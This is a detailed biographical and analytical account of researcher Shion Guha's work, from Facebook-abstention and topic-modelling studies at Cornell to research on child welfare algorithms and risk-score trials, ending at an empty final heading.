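# Shion Guha's career and research, from Cornell to the University of Toronto

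## Education and doctoral research at Cornell

Shion Guha is an assistant professor in the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information, with a cross-appointment in computer science, and studies how governments use algorithms to make decisions about people. Guha earned two degrees in India and a PhD at Cornell University, then taught computer science at Marquette University in Milwaukee from 2016 to 2021, according to the University of Toronto's profile page, *Shion Guha*. At Marquette, Guha and several doctoral students began studying the scoring tools and written records of Wisconsin's child welfare system. Guha moved to Toronto in 2021 and has since worked on algorithms in colleges, child welfare and other public services. Guha's doctoral research was about social media, but one of its methods, topic modeling, was also used in the later Wisconsin research on caseworkers' notes.

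Guha's doctorate was in information science, which studies how people and organisations produce, store, find and use information. The field overlaps with human-computer interaction, which studies how people use computer systems and how to design systems that suit them. Much of Guha's later work concerns predictive risk models, which are statistical models that use past records to estimate how likely a person or family is to have a bad outcome. To build one, an analyst takes old cases with known outcomes, such as families that a child welfare agency once investigated, and fits a formula that gives a weight to each recorded fact, like the number of earlier reports or a parent's age. The formula then produces a probability or score for a new family, which a caseworker may see. Guha's Facebook research also relied heavily on logistic regression, a common formula for yes-or-no outcomes.

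### Degrees and early papers

Guha's CV lists a bachelor's degree in business administration, specialising in information systems, from Jadavpur University in Kolkata (2008) and a master's in information science from the Indian Statistical Institute (2010). Guha then earned two degrees at Cornell, a master's in information science in 2014 and a PhD in information science and statistics in 2016. Sources disagree about which campus of the Indian Statistical Institute Guha attended. The CV lists Bangalore, while *Shion Guha*, a staff profile from Parkview Health, the Indiana hospital system where Guha became a visiting scientist in 2020, lists Kolkata. Bangalore is more likely, because the CV is Guha's own account and also lists a 2012 talk to a research group on that campus. The CV doesn't give the dissertation's title or committee.

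Guha's first papers, from 2007, were about what people in Calcutta would pay for clean water and how to plan the restoration of a heritage building. At Cornell, Guha's work on social media began with location sharing. In 2013 Guha and Jeremy Birnholtz studied users of foursquare, an app for sharing one's location with friends. They showed that worries about surveillance led people to avoid certain features, according to a later summary in *Missing Photos, Suffering Withdrawal, or Finding Freedom?* (Baumer, Guha and colleagues, 2015). Guha and Stephen Wicker published two more location studies in 2015, one on whether people in location-based networks monitor others who resemble them and one on predicting false location reports by questioning participants during their daily lives.

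### Why people went back to Facebook

The 2015 article with Eric Baumer, then a research associate at Cornell, used data from 99 Days of Freedom, a protest in which people pledged to stay off Facebook for 99 days. In June 2014 three researchers had published an experiment on hundreds of thousands of Facebook users. They had shown some users fewer positive posts in their news feeds and others fewer negative ones, then counted the emotional words those users wrote. Many readers found this manipulation distasteful. Merijn Straathof, art director at the Dutch advertising firm Just, responded by trying to stay off Facebook for 99 days himself, and the firm turned the idea into a public campaign. More than 40,000 people took the pledge.

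Just emailed participants surveys after 33, 66 and 99 days. Baumer contacted Straathof, who shared anonymised answers from consenting participants. The Cornell group suggested questions, but Just's staff chose the final wording. Baumer and colleagues wanted to know which people broke the pledge and returned early, which they called reversion. Of the 3,539 people who answered at day 33, 800 had returned (22.6%). At day 66 the figure was 195 of 1,266 (15.4%), and at day 99 it was 100 of 440 (22.7%). Few people answered more than one survey, so the group analysed each as a separate data set.

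Logistic regression was the common tool. If *p* is the probability that a respondent returned, the model sets log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) equal to a constant plus a weighted sum of the predictors. Raising *e* to the power of a predictor's weight gives its odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1.5 means a one-unit increase in the predictor multiplies the odds of returning by 1.5, and a ratio below 1 means the odds fall.

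The group began with ratings and demographics. At day 33, each step up in how hard people found it to stay away multiplied the odds of return by 1.52, and each step up in how often they had used Facebook before the pledge multiplied them by 1.65. Better moods lowered the odds (0.82 a step), as did the belief that other people checked Facebook very often (0.38). Baumer and colleagues had expected that belief to raise the odds, and suggested that people find it harder to stay away when they see themselves as heavier users than those around them.

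Respondents also ticked words from a list of 45 adjectives to describe the experience. Factor analysis, which looks for items that people tend to choose together, reduced the list to 14 or 15 groups in each survey. In all three surveys, people who ticked words about surveillance, such as "watched" or "monitored", were less likely to return to Facebook. Those who ticked words about managing impressions, such as "self-conscious" or "on-stage", were more likely to. Words that suggested addiction predicted return at days 33 and 99. The groups accounted for only 21% to 34% of the variation in the answers, and it was unclear from the question whether people were describing the pledge or Facebook itself. Baumer and colleagues took "watched" to mean that time away had made people more aware of being watched on the site.

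The odds ratios match their weights in the day 33 ratings, but not in most of the other results for ratings and adjectives. The surveillance group at day 33, for example, has a weight of −0.320, which implies an odds ratio of 0.73, but the table gives 0.319. Only the directions of these effects are usable, not their sizes. The prose and the tables also conflict on direction in two places. The paper reports that in every survey, people who found abstaining harder were more likely to return, but the day 66 weight is negative. It also cites the "enjoyable" adjectives as a sign that a good mood kept people away, but in the table those adjectives raise the odds of return.

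The group analyzed the free-text answers with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together across many texts. A reader then interprets these groups as themes. The group left out the questions that only returners had answered and used each person's mix of topics as predictors. People who wrote about withdrawal were more likely to return, with an odds ratio of 1.38 at day 33. One of them had dreamed on the ninth day of logging in by accident. People who wrote about missing photos and family news were less likely to return, with odds ratios of 0.85 at day 33 and 0.69 at day 66. The group guessed that these people may have seen the pictures through a relative's account or may have met these friends and relatives regularly anyway. Of the 32 topics tested across the two surveys, five passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, compared with the one or two expected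 by chance. Withdrawal is the best supported of the five because it passed by the widest margin and agrees with the results for the adjectives.

The evidence on other social media is mixed. In the ratings, people who used other platforms more were less likely to return to Facebook, but at day 66 a topic about other social media was associated with higher odds of return (1.45). Baumer and colleagues noticed that many answers under this topic reflected on the place of social media in the writer's life. They proposed that some of these people had found a way of using Facebook that they could accept, so returning was a success for them. This explanation fits the quotations, but the group proposed it after seeing the conflict and did not test it separately.

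The sample limits all of these findings. Roughly one in ten of those who pledged answered a survey, people who had returned to Facebook may have been less willing to answer, and a campaign prompted by anger at Facebook probably attracted people who already cared about privacy. The researchers also wrote that their data could not show whether anyone was clinically addicted, only that some people described their experience that way. Cornell nevertheless titled its news release *Addicted to Facebook* (2015), and NBC News, the Huffington Post, the Daily Mail and others covered the study that December. Later work by other researchers suggests that the pattern was not limited to this campaign. In *Do I Stay or Do I Go?*, Grandhi, Plotnick and Hiltz (2019) analysed written answers from 680 people and found that earlier results about leaving and returning to a single platform held on several others.

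### Grounded theory and a topic model on the same answers

A second article, published after Guha had moved to Marquette, was based on the same surveys. Researchers at the time had two main ways of making sense of thousands of written answers. They could read them all closely or use software to sort them, and there was little evidence on whether the two methods led to similar conclusions. In *Comparing Grounded Theory and Topic Modeling*, Baumer, Mimno and colleagues (2017) tried both on the answers of the 1,095 people who had gone back to Facebook. Each of them had been asked by Just how they felt about returning and how their friends reacted. The researchers split into two groups with no members in common, and compared results only when both had finished.

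One group followed grounded theory, a qualitative method in which researchers build categories from close reading of the data instead of fixing them in advance. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set it out in 1967 as an alternative to starting with a theory and collecting data to test it. Two researchers removed the answers that were not in English and read the rest repeatedly, noting recurring ideas. They created categories, then changed, merged or dropped them as further answers failed to fit. Next they grouped the categories into broader themes and wrote memos on how the themes related, which led them to revise the themes. A full grounded theory study would also collect new data as the theory develops, but the surveys were already complete, so the group claimed only to follow the method's principles.

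This reading produced five themes:

- triggers for returning, such as work or the birth of a child
- social connection and the need to communicate
- morality, since many people described going back as a personal failing (one compared it to cheating on a spouse)
- renegotiating use, which covered both new limits and a feeling of having lost control
- friends' reactions

The researchers tied all five to a single idea, the respondents' sense of control over their own use of technology.

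The other group used latent Dirichlet allocation, a common topic model. It treats each topic as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and each text as a mixture of topics. The probability of word *w* in text *d* is the sum, over all topics *k*, of P(*w* | *k*) × P(*k* | *d*). Only the words are visible, so an algorithm has to estimate both sets of probabilities. It first assigns each word in each text to a random topic. It then reassigns the words one by one, favouring topics that are already common in that text and already include that word often. Over thousands of passes, words that keep appearing together end up in the same topics. The algorithm ignores grammar and word order.

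The researchers treated each of the 2,190 answers as one text. They put everything in lower case, removed very common words such as "the" and "and", and chose ten topics after trying numbers between 5 and 30. They ran the model from ten random starting points to see which topics were stable. For each topic, they looked at the 25 most probable words, read the 50 answers in which the topic was strongest, and wrote a label by hand. They set aside three topics: one of words in other languages, one of remarks about a confusing survey instruction, and one that changed drastically from run to run. The remaining seven matched the other group's themes as follows.

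| Topic | Where it matched the grounded theory themes |
|---|---|
| Positive response from friends | Friends' reactions |
| Necessary for communication | Triggers; need to communicate |
| No reaction | Friends' reactions |
| Brief, focused, guilty return | Triggers (looking something up); morality (qualified guilt) |
| Negative emotions | Morality (guilt); renegotiating use (little control) |
| Stories, obliged return | Triggers (major life events); social connection; friends' reactions |
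| Positive emotions, changed use | Renegotiating use (more control); social connection |

Every theme had some counterpart among the topics, and every topic the group kept had one among the themes. But the topics were narrower. Several covered particular kinds of trigger, and none covered triggers in general. The topic modelling group also did not draw its results together under an idea like control. The close reading took two people several hours a week for about two and a half months, whereas one person ran and wrote up the topic model in a few hours over two days.

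How much the agreement proves is debatable. The topics and themes did not correspond one to one, so Baumer and colleagues thought a numerical measure of agreement would be meaningless and relied on their own judgement. The topic labels also came from a person who had read the strongest answers for each topic, and the authors said this reading gave them their most valuable insights. The comparison was therefore partly between a reader who saw every answer and one who saw a selection made by software. All five authors had also written the 2015 article based on these surveys, so both groups may have already been somewhat familiar with the answers. The result does support the more modest use of topic models that the authors recommended, which is to choose what to read and to group texts that probably belong together.

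They also asked why a method that ignores meaning should produce results so close to a human reading, since nothing in its mathematics guarantees topics that make sense to people. Human readers might unconsciously be picking up the same regularities in wording as the algorithm. The authors thought it more likely that abstract experiences such as guilt affect people's choice of words in ways an algorithm can detect without understanding the experiences. A single data set was not enough to show which explanation was right.

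Guha had been working on this question with Michael Muller, a researcher at IBM, since at least May 2015, when the two gave a joint talk at a human-computer interaction meeting. That summer Guha was a graduate research intern at IBM Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in a group working on data science and user experience. In 2016 Muller and Guha published *Machine Learning and Grounded Theory Method* with colleagues including Baumer and David Mimno, the Cornell specialist in topic models. The paper argued that the two approaches had more in common than most researchers supposed and proposed ways to combine them into "stronger hybrid theories". Guha and Muller also published two papers that year on what predicts employees' engagement with their work, and later wrote a textbook with three other researchers. Guha completed the doctorate in 2016 and started at Marquette that autumn.

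## Marquette University and the Wisconsin child welfare studies

At Marquette, a Catholic university, Guha taught artificial intelligence, data mining, visual analytics and the introductory data science course. Guha also created a course on the ethics of data and algorithms, probably the one listed on Guha's CV as Social and Ethical Implications of Data (2018). In a 2020 interview with U.S. Catholic, *AI and ethics aren't mutually exclusive, says this scientist*, Guha recalled expecting about ten students, but the course filled up and had a waiting list.

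Guha's main grants began in 2019. The National Science Foundation gave him $175,000 (award 1850517, 2019 to 2021) through a programme for early-career researchers. The Northwestern Mutual Data Science Institute gave $100,000 and Facebook gave $50,000, and both helped pay for the first child welfare study. Marquette gave him its $50,000 Way-Klingler Early Career Award.

Guha served on the doctoral committees of Devansh Saxena, Fayika Farhat Nova and Md. Romael Haque, and advised Katy Weathington's master's degree. All three doctoral students were still at Marquette when Guha left in 2021, and Weathington had gone on to a doctorate in information science at the University of Colorado Boulder. Haque and Weathington studied crime maps of Milwaukee with Guha, including the effects of leaving the mapping software's default settings unchanged. Nova led studies of online harassment in Bangladesh,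 first on anonymous social media and later among hijra, a marginalised gender community.

Saxena led the child welfare research. Child welfare agencies in the United States investigate reports of abuse and neglect, and can ask a court to place a child in foster care. Guha told U.S. Catholic that Wisconsin's Department of Children and Families had been under a lawsuit from the American Civil Liberties Union for 20 years. Guha said the department had met most of the settlement's 13 goals but still struggled with placement stability, which means keeping a child in one foster home rather than moving them repeatedly. Guha was working on this with one of the department's nonprofit contractors. In early 2020, the plan was to build a predictive system from casenotes, caseworkers' written records of their contacts with families. The state had stored 25 years of casenotes, and Guha thought they contained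 knowledge about what helps children that ordinary data lacked.

### The review of 50 publications

The group also reviewed systems that others had built or proposed. For *A Human-Centered Review*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020) searched several academic libraries for terms such as "foster care" together with terms such as "regression" and "machine learning", then followed citations to find more. They kept papers and agency reports from any date that discussed a system's method, inputs and target. They found 43 peer-reviewed papers and seven agency reports. Of these, 27 described an actual system and 23 proposed one.

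More than half of the systems (28) predicted the risk that someone would mistreat a child in future. Another 15 recommended a type of placement, such as a foster home or a residential centre, and five looked for the features of successful placements. Only two tried to match a child with particular foster parents, although social work research had linked good matches to more stable placements. Most of the systems used regression or similar statistics, and 16 used machine learning.

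The inputs were mostly facts about what had gone wrong in a family. Thirty publications used a child's traumatic experiences and 26 used the parents' problems and needs, but only 11 used the child's strengths. Only two included anything about the agency, such as staff vacancies, and one included the caseworker's training and caseload. Saxena and colleagues thought this was a serious gap because a study in San Diego County had attributed 70% of placement moves to policy or the system. They also objected that developers often used an agency's judgment that maltreatment had occurred as the target, because that judgment varies with state law, funding and workload.

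Saxena and colleagues also argued that regression works well for average cases but poorly for outliers, which in child welfare are the most severe cases. This is a fair concern about models that predict an average level of need. It applies less clearly to models that estimate the probability of a rare event, as many risk models do. Saxena and colleagues acknowledged earlier findings that risk models predict maltreatment more accurately than unaided judgment, but complained that the models were of little use to caseworkers, who often disagreed with their predictions.

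The review shows what researchers had worked on, but not how many families each system affected, because it counted proposals and tools in daily use equally. The reviewers recommended involving caseworkers and families in design, and thought topic models could extract useful predictors from casenotes. In Marquette University's news release *Decision-making algorithms used by the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020), Guha urged agencies to turn to matching children with foster parents. The review received an honourable mention at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

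### A year of workshops

In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's interview *Why we shouldn't "move fast and break things"*, Guha described about a year of workshops with caseworkers, department heads and child welfare researchers. The hard part was getting people to discuss their values as well as their objectives. The government wanted to balance spending against good outcomes, while the people working in Wisconsin's child welfare system wanted a good outcome for every child.

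By the end, Guha had concluded that "what they really wanted was not what they told me they wanted". They wanted help making sense of case histories rather than a probability of harm. When a new child arrived, staff wanted to find earlier children in similar circumstances and see which services had worked for them. Guha said that a researcher who had been given only the data would have built a risk model, which would have led to poor outcomes.

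That last claim is a prediction, since nobody built the risk model and compared the results. Guha is also the only source for the account of the workshops. Still, the account helps explain why the later studies used casenotes to understand the system, when Guha had planned in early 2020 to use them to predict outcomes.

### How a score sets foster parents' pay

Meanwhile, Saxena was observing how staff used their existing tools at an agency that served about 900 families under contract to the state. From August 2019 to March 2020, Saxena attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The framework divides decisions made with algorithms into three elements, each with three parts, drawn from earlier research on public administration, technology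 and society. The paper uses them to analyse the fieldwork.

The clearest example is foster parents' pay. Within 30 days of a child's arrival in care and every six months afterwards, caseworkers must score the child's recent behaviour and needs using the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS). CANS was originally meant for planning care, but the state also uses the scores to calculate foster parents' pay, which is higher for children with higher needs.

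| Element | Its parts | In the decision on pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic processes | Resources and constraints; administration and training; laws and policies | The state requires CANS, but busy caseworkers often have time to interview only the foster parents |
| Human discretion | Professional expertise; value judgments; rules of thumb | Caseworkers change the scores to reach a rate that foster parents will accept |
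| Algorithmic decision-making | Relevant data; type of decision support; degree of uncertainty | The scores cover 30 days of behaviour and miss underlying trauma, yet they produce a fixed rate |

Foster parents who help a child recover can therefore lose income, because the child's needs score falls. If they object to the rate, caseworkers raise the scores, partly to protect the child. Foster parents who cannot afford the care may end the placement, and another move can do lasting harm. Of the 20 people interviewed, 18 complained that CANS left them no room for discretion. One supervisor said CANS "has become all about the rate". The practice also distorts the data, because a model trained on these scores would treat a negotiated payment as a measure of a child's mental health.

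Staff preferred 7ei, a tool the agency had developed itself. A team uses it to discuss and score seven aspects of how a child and the caregivers are coping with trauma, and then plans next steps. The tool makes no predictions. The agency's leaders refused to combine the seven scores into one index because they expected staff to manipulate a single number. Seventeen interviewees said 7ei built their expertise, though eleven said it added to their workload.

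Saxena and colleagues concluded that algorithms should support discretion, not replace it. The contrast between CANS and 7ei fits that conclusion, but the two tools differ in more than one way. CANS is mandatory, produces a fixed result and affects people's income, and none of this is true of 7ei. Much of the manipulation of CANS resulted from its effect on income, so it is hard to infer how staff would treat a purely advisory risk score. None of the four tools in the study estimated a family's risk from its past records.

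### What the casenotes recorded

Saxena's dissertation, summarised in Saxena (2022), *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector*, consisted of two studies of algorithms at work and two of casenotes. In the first casenote study, *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022), Saxena and colleagues applied the same kind of topic model Guha had used on the Facebook answers. They found work that job descriptions and earlier observation had missed, and evidence that caseworkers had less power over decisions than the public tends to assume.

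In a smaller project, reported in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena and Sage (2022) compared scores from the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM) with casenotes by workers who had used it. WARM is a risk questionnaire that more than 30 states have adopted, and developers have reused it in more complex algorithms. Saxena and Sage reported, as an initial finding, that the scores did not match what the workers had written about risk. The mismatch alone can't show whether the scores or the notes were more accurate.

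The fullest study is *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023). Wellpoint Care Network, a child welfare agency, supplied 12,391 casenotes about 462 families. The agency's family preservation team, which helps parents get their children back, worked with these families between May 2019 and December 2021.

The researchers first read the notes of 30 families. They then used Correlation Explanation, a topic model that lets researchers steer topics with chosen "anchor" words. The model measures how strongly words occur together by their total correlation, which for words *X*₁ to *Xₙ* is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

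TC(*X*) = Σ H(*Xᵢ*) − H(*X*₁, …, *Xₙ*)

Entropy measures uncertainty. Total correlation, which is calculated from the words' entropies, is zero if the words occur independently and grows as they become more predictable from one another. The model finds topics that explain as much of this correlation as possible.

The group chose anchor words for four kinds of factor:

- risks in the family, such as "drug" and "violent"
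- protective factors, such as "support" and "care"
- systemic factors, such as "rent" and "job"
- procedural factors, such as "court" and "attorney"

They tried every combination of 4 to 20 topics and anchor strengths of 1 to 6, and chose 19 topics at strength 6 based on total correlation, which rises with both. Four of the authors then labelled the topics from keywords and sample notes. An anchor strength above 5 strongly forces topics to form around the chosen words, so the four-way division was largely an assumption of the study. The close reading of the notes is better evidence for the paper's argument than topics of all four kinds appearing in the results.

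The argument is that the child welfare system creates some of the risk that its tools then measure. In one case, a mother told her caseworker about rodents in her home. The caseworker spoke to the landlord, but also carried out a safety assessment that permanently added the new hazard to the family's file. In another, parents missed supervised visits with their son because they were looking for stable housing, which they believed the judge wanted. The caseworker mainly wanted documents to prove where they had been.

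Saxena and colleagues described how such records can raise a later score. Courts have often ordered the same set of services for every parent, whether or not the family needed them. Each service produces more assessments and data. Parents who refuse may face closer monitoring, and WARM has an item for parents' cooperation with the agency. If someone reports the family again, a model that uses past contact with public services will tend to give the family a higher score. That makes another investigation more likely, and the investigation adds to the record.

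The group also split the notes of families with more than 40 agency contacts into ten equal parts and followed the topics over time. Discussion of risk rose and fell as parents lost jobs, found housing or completed classes. The researchers argued that a score from a single moment misses these changes, and that models built on the assumption that danger will grow without intervention inflate scores and lead to too many investigations.

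The casenotes support the first steps of this account better than the last. They show agencies collecting information that parents could hardly refuse to give. But the group did not calculate risk scores for these families or compare the families with similar ones outside the system, so it could not measure how much past contact raised a score or how often a high score was wrong. The notes also give only the caseworkers' side.

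The 2023 paper also warned against using casenotes to predict maltreatment, although the 2020 review had expressed hope that this would become possible. Some workers wrote far more detail than others, inexperienced ones might leave out their mistakes, and a risk recorded in the notes might already have passed. Guha discussed predictive models more broadly in a later talk, "Deconstructing risk in predictive risk models", in the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series*. According to the abstract, much of the models' training data comes from older risk assessments, which raises the question of what the models are really predicting.

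### Experiments with risk scores

According to a 2021 ACLU survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare and 11 were using it. The best evidence in favour of such tools comes from randomised trials. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills tested a risk score in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. They revised their results in February 2026.

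In that county, teams of about five workers decide which reports to investigate, and they investigate about 30%. The study covered 4,681 children. For a random half of households, the team had a score available during its discussion, though workers could ignore it. The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. Its developers had fitted a form of logistic regression to about 500,000 earlier records. Given one child whom the agency later removed and one whom it did not, the model ranked the removed child higher about 76% of the time.

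Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure harm independently of the agency. Their index combined six kinds of visit, including avoidable emergency visits and visits for injuries and for substance exposure.

| Outcome when the score was available | Change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Combined harm index | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Hospital admissions with an injury | −21% | 0.068 |
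| Visits with a confirmed maltreatment code | −16% | 0.585 |
| Share of children in the worst 1% of the index | −60% | 0.004 |

All six kinds of visit fell, which is encouraging, but none of the changes was statistically significant at the usual 5% level on its own. Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes before the trial, but not the combined index or the analysis of the worst 1%. Their estimates also changed between versions, and in January 2025 they had put the fall in child injuries at 29%. If the result for the most harmed children holds, it weakens the concern in the 2020 review about regression and severe cases, because the tool was a regression model.

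The findings on race are less certain. Teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and the gap largely disappeared when teams had the score. But the sample included only 170 Black children. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink, but not by a statistically significant amount. Earlier versions of the paper reported a significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills traced to a software error.

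A second trial found similar results for children's outcomes. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors saw a score, foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence of wider racial gaps. But later reports are a weaker measure than hospital records, because they depend on who is watching a family and whether the child still lives at home.

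These trials provide evidence against part of Guha's criticism. The Colorado tool fits the claim that scores partly measure a family's history with the system. Most of its predictive power came from past child welfare contact, it did not use the current allegation, and it predicted the agency's own decision to remove a child. But among children whose scores workers never saw, those with higher scores had more of the hospital visits linked to maltreatment. Past contact was therefore informative about danger to children, which the Wisconsin casenotes could not have shown.

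The Colorado results also count against the warning that risk scores lead to too many investigations, at least when workers are free to disregard the scores. The total number of investigations did not rise, and teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers time looking up a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The Northampton result is less reassuring, since more children there went into foster care.

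Neither trial measured the burdens described in the Wisconsin casenotes, such as unnecessary services, missed work and the strain of constant monitoring. The Colorado teams could use their tool only when deciding whether to investigate, whereas the Wisconsin families were already receiving services, often under court order. Both lines of research support leaving workers some discretion. Grimon and Mills estimated that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, and Saxena and colleagues also recommended tools that support workers' judgment. The research differs on whether a risk score is worth having. According to Guha, the Wisconsin agency did not want one, while the Colorado teams chose to consult theirs in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

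## The move to Toronto, the lab and public work

The University of Toronto hired Guha in 2021 to help develop a new programme in human-centred data science, an approach to building data-driven systems that includes design with users, social theory and field testing. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute interview, Guha said he applied because Toronto was one of the first universities in the world to start such a programme.

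An early 2025 profile lists Guha as coordinator of the human-centred data science concentration, in addition to his posts in information and computer science. He was still an assistant professor in 2026, according to the October copy of his University of Toronto profile and his entry in the university's list of experts for journalists. His courses cover programming, experimental design, data-driven policymaking and topic models, which he had already used to analyse Facebook users' answers and Wisconsin casenotes.

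Soon after Guha arrived, the university gave him a Connaught New Researcher Award. His faculty profile dates it to 2021, but his profile at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds and organises research networks, dates it to 2022. An award for the 2021–22 academic year would explain the difference. Guha also belongs to a CIFAR network on using AI to predict and prevent diabetes.

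In 2021, Guha became a faculty affiliate of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, a University of Toronto institute where legal scholars, data scientists and others study how technology affects society. He held a faculty fellowship there from 2023 to 2025. The October 2026 profile lists no later role there. Guha told the institute that his Wisconsin research had a serious gap because it had not involved legal scholars or the family courts. He hoped to work with the institute's lawyers on how to write laws about AI.

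### The lab and its students

Guha directs the Human-Centred Data Science Lab, which works with agencies in child welfare, healthcare and homelessness services. According to the University of Toronto profile, the lab's members study how agencies develop and use models. They also audit systems, systematically testing their data, outputs and effects, and work with agencies to decide how to judge them. The lab tries to produce things agencies can use immediately, such as checklists for buying software and guides for introducing it.

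In a 2022 interview with the podcast Radical AI, Guha explained why purchasing matters. Local governments tend to accept the lowest bid, he said, so small companies and startups build many of their systems, and officials who know little about algorithms are easy to impress. In the University of Toronto article *Professor Shion Guha scrutinizes the growing use of algorithms*, he recommended that child welfare agencies include people from outside technology when they choose a system.

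The October 2026 profile lists five current doctoral students. Seh Young (Erina) Moon, second author of the 2023 study of Wisconsin casenotes, studies how public agencies make decisions and what happens when they introduce AI. Kelly McConvey studies algorithms in higher education. *This is not a data problem* (McConvey and Guha, 2024) examined the data and algorithms used at a public college in Ontario.

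Victoria Chui works on algorithms for healthcare. For a 2023 master's thesis at Toronto, Chui developed models for surgical wards and compared their results with earlier research. Christelle Tessono is not in the early 2025 profile, and so is probably the newest of the five. The current profile does not give Tessono's research topic.

Guha and Ishtiaque Ahmed, who had worked together on studies of privacy in Bangladesh, both supervise Ramaravind Kommiya Mothilal. Kommiya Mothilal's website describes research on the assumptions people make when working on AI safety, and on how to test whether a language model's reasoning is consistent and well supported. In April 2026 Kommiya Mothilal was preparing a workshop on Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that federal departments use to rate the risks of automated decision systems.

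### The textbook and the method

MIT Press published *Human-Centered Data Science: An Introduction* in 2022. Guha wrote it with Cecilia Aragon of the University of Washington, Marina Kogan of the University of Utah, Michael Muller of IBM Research and Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge. He told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that the five of them were among the first people to discuss the field under that name, at a conference workshop in 2016. His CV lists two more workshops in 2020, one of which involved all five. They chose to write a practical textbook because they thought data science courses left out much of what happens when people put models to use.

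The main idea of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Human-Centered Data Science* (2022) is that data scientists make choices at every stage of their work. The book encourages them to make those choices visible and to consider where their data came from. It introduces common statistical and algorithmic techniques alongside tools from social science, and covers collaboration and using charts to tell a story.

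Guha said in the institute's interview that the method begins with a study of the system where the model will be used. An example from the Radical AI interview shows what a data scientist could miss without that study. Some child welfare assessments include a question about whether there is fresh food in the home, and a caseworker may open the fridge to check. The form has no place to record that local shops sell little fresh food. A model trained on the answers would therefore treat poor local supply as a sign of neglect.

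The next step is design, which Guha divided into theoretical, participatory and speculative parts. Theoretical design means basing the model on what researchers already know about the subject, so a child welfare model should draw on social work theory. In participatory design, the people the system affects help interpret and shape it. In speculative design, which Guha compared to the television series *Black Mirror*, people imagine a different system altogether. This can lead a team to drop the original plan, as happened in the Wisconsin workshops when staff turned out to want help comparing case histories.

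Finally, the team tests the system in the field for six months to a year before an agency adopts it. Guha said six-week evaluations were common and considered them too short.

The Wisconsin work followed this method only in part. Guha did not mention parents or children among the people at the workshops, although child welfare decisions affect them most. His own example of participation also involved specialists interpreting a model. None of the Wisconsin studies described earlier included a long field test of a new tool. Guha said the state had used his work to make changes with good outcomes, but did not say what they were.

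### Fair models and biased decisions

Much research on algorithmic fairness tries to give a model a mathematical property, such as making the same kind of error equally often for different groups. Guha objected that this treats the model as if it worked alone. In practice a person sees the output and decides what to do, and that person may be biased.

In a made-up example of how this could happen, a tool wrongly flags 20% of the families who would never harm a child in each of two groups, A and B. The tool meets one common definition of fairness, equal false positive rates, but staff follow up its warnings more often for group A.

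| Among families who would never harm a child | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 20% | 20% |
| Investigated if flagged | 90% | 60% |
| Investigated if not flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Investigated overall | 26% | 20% |

The overall rate for group A is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.26. For group B it is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.20. Innocent families in group A therefore face more investigations, although the tool treats both groups alike.

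Guha went further and said that biased people make the algorithm biased too. A single round of biased decisions does not change the algorithm, because the tool's flags stay the same. It can become biased later if the agency trains a new version on records of whom staff investigated. People can also make the result fairer, since a caseworker may know something that corrects a model's mistake.

The same arithmetic supports formal fairness methods. If the tool flagged 30% of these families in group A and 20% in group B, and staff followed up 90% of flagged and 10% of unflagged families in both groups, they would investigate 34% of group A and 26% of group B. The agency could run a fairness test on past records to find that problem before the tool affected anyone, and repeat the test after every update. Guha accepted part of this case on Radical AI. He said that human judgment in government is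 also biased, and that fairness checks, audits and transparency are as important as studying how people make decisions.

The Colorado trial's uncertain findings on race also suggest that a score can make decisions more even across racial groups. Guha's argument is therefore a good reason to check the final decisions as well as the model, but it does not show that a fair model is pointless.

Checking decisions also means looking at how much discretion staff have to depart from a rule or an algorithm's output. Guha wanted agencies to decide who may override a score and to record when staff disagree with it. An experienced worker might follow a score that seems wrong for fear that a supervisor will punish them, while an unsure one might trust it too much. Training also matters. Guha asked what a caseworker is supposed to do after learning that a child has a 53% chance of being the subject of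 a neglect report within six months.

Guha's preference for slow testing has a drawback that he did not discuss in the institute's interview. A year of workshops, as in Wisconsin, followed by a year in the field would delay a new system by two years, and the agency would meanwhile keep its old way of working, which might be worse. If the fall in serious harm in the Colorado trial was real, some children in the half of households without a score probably suffered harm that a score could have helped prevent.

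But without that comparison, nobody would have had good evidence that the score helped. Random assignment also let the other half of the households benefit from the start, if it did help. Agencies can reduce what families lose by waiting if they introduce a tool for some of them while testing it. This is harder to justify when a tool could do serious damage, which Guha feared from systems that agencies adopt too quickly.

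### Public comment and policy advice

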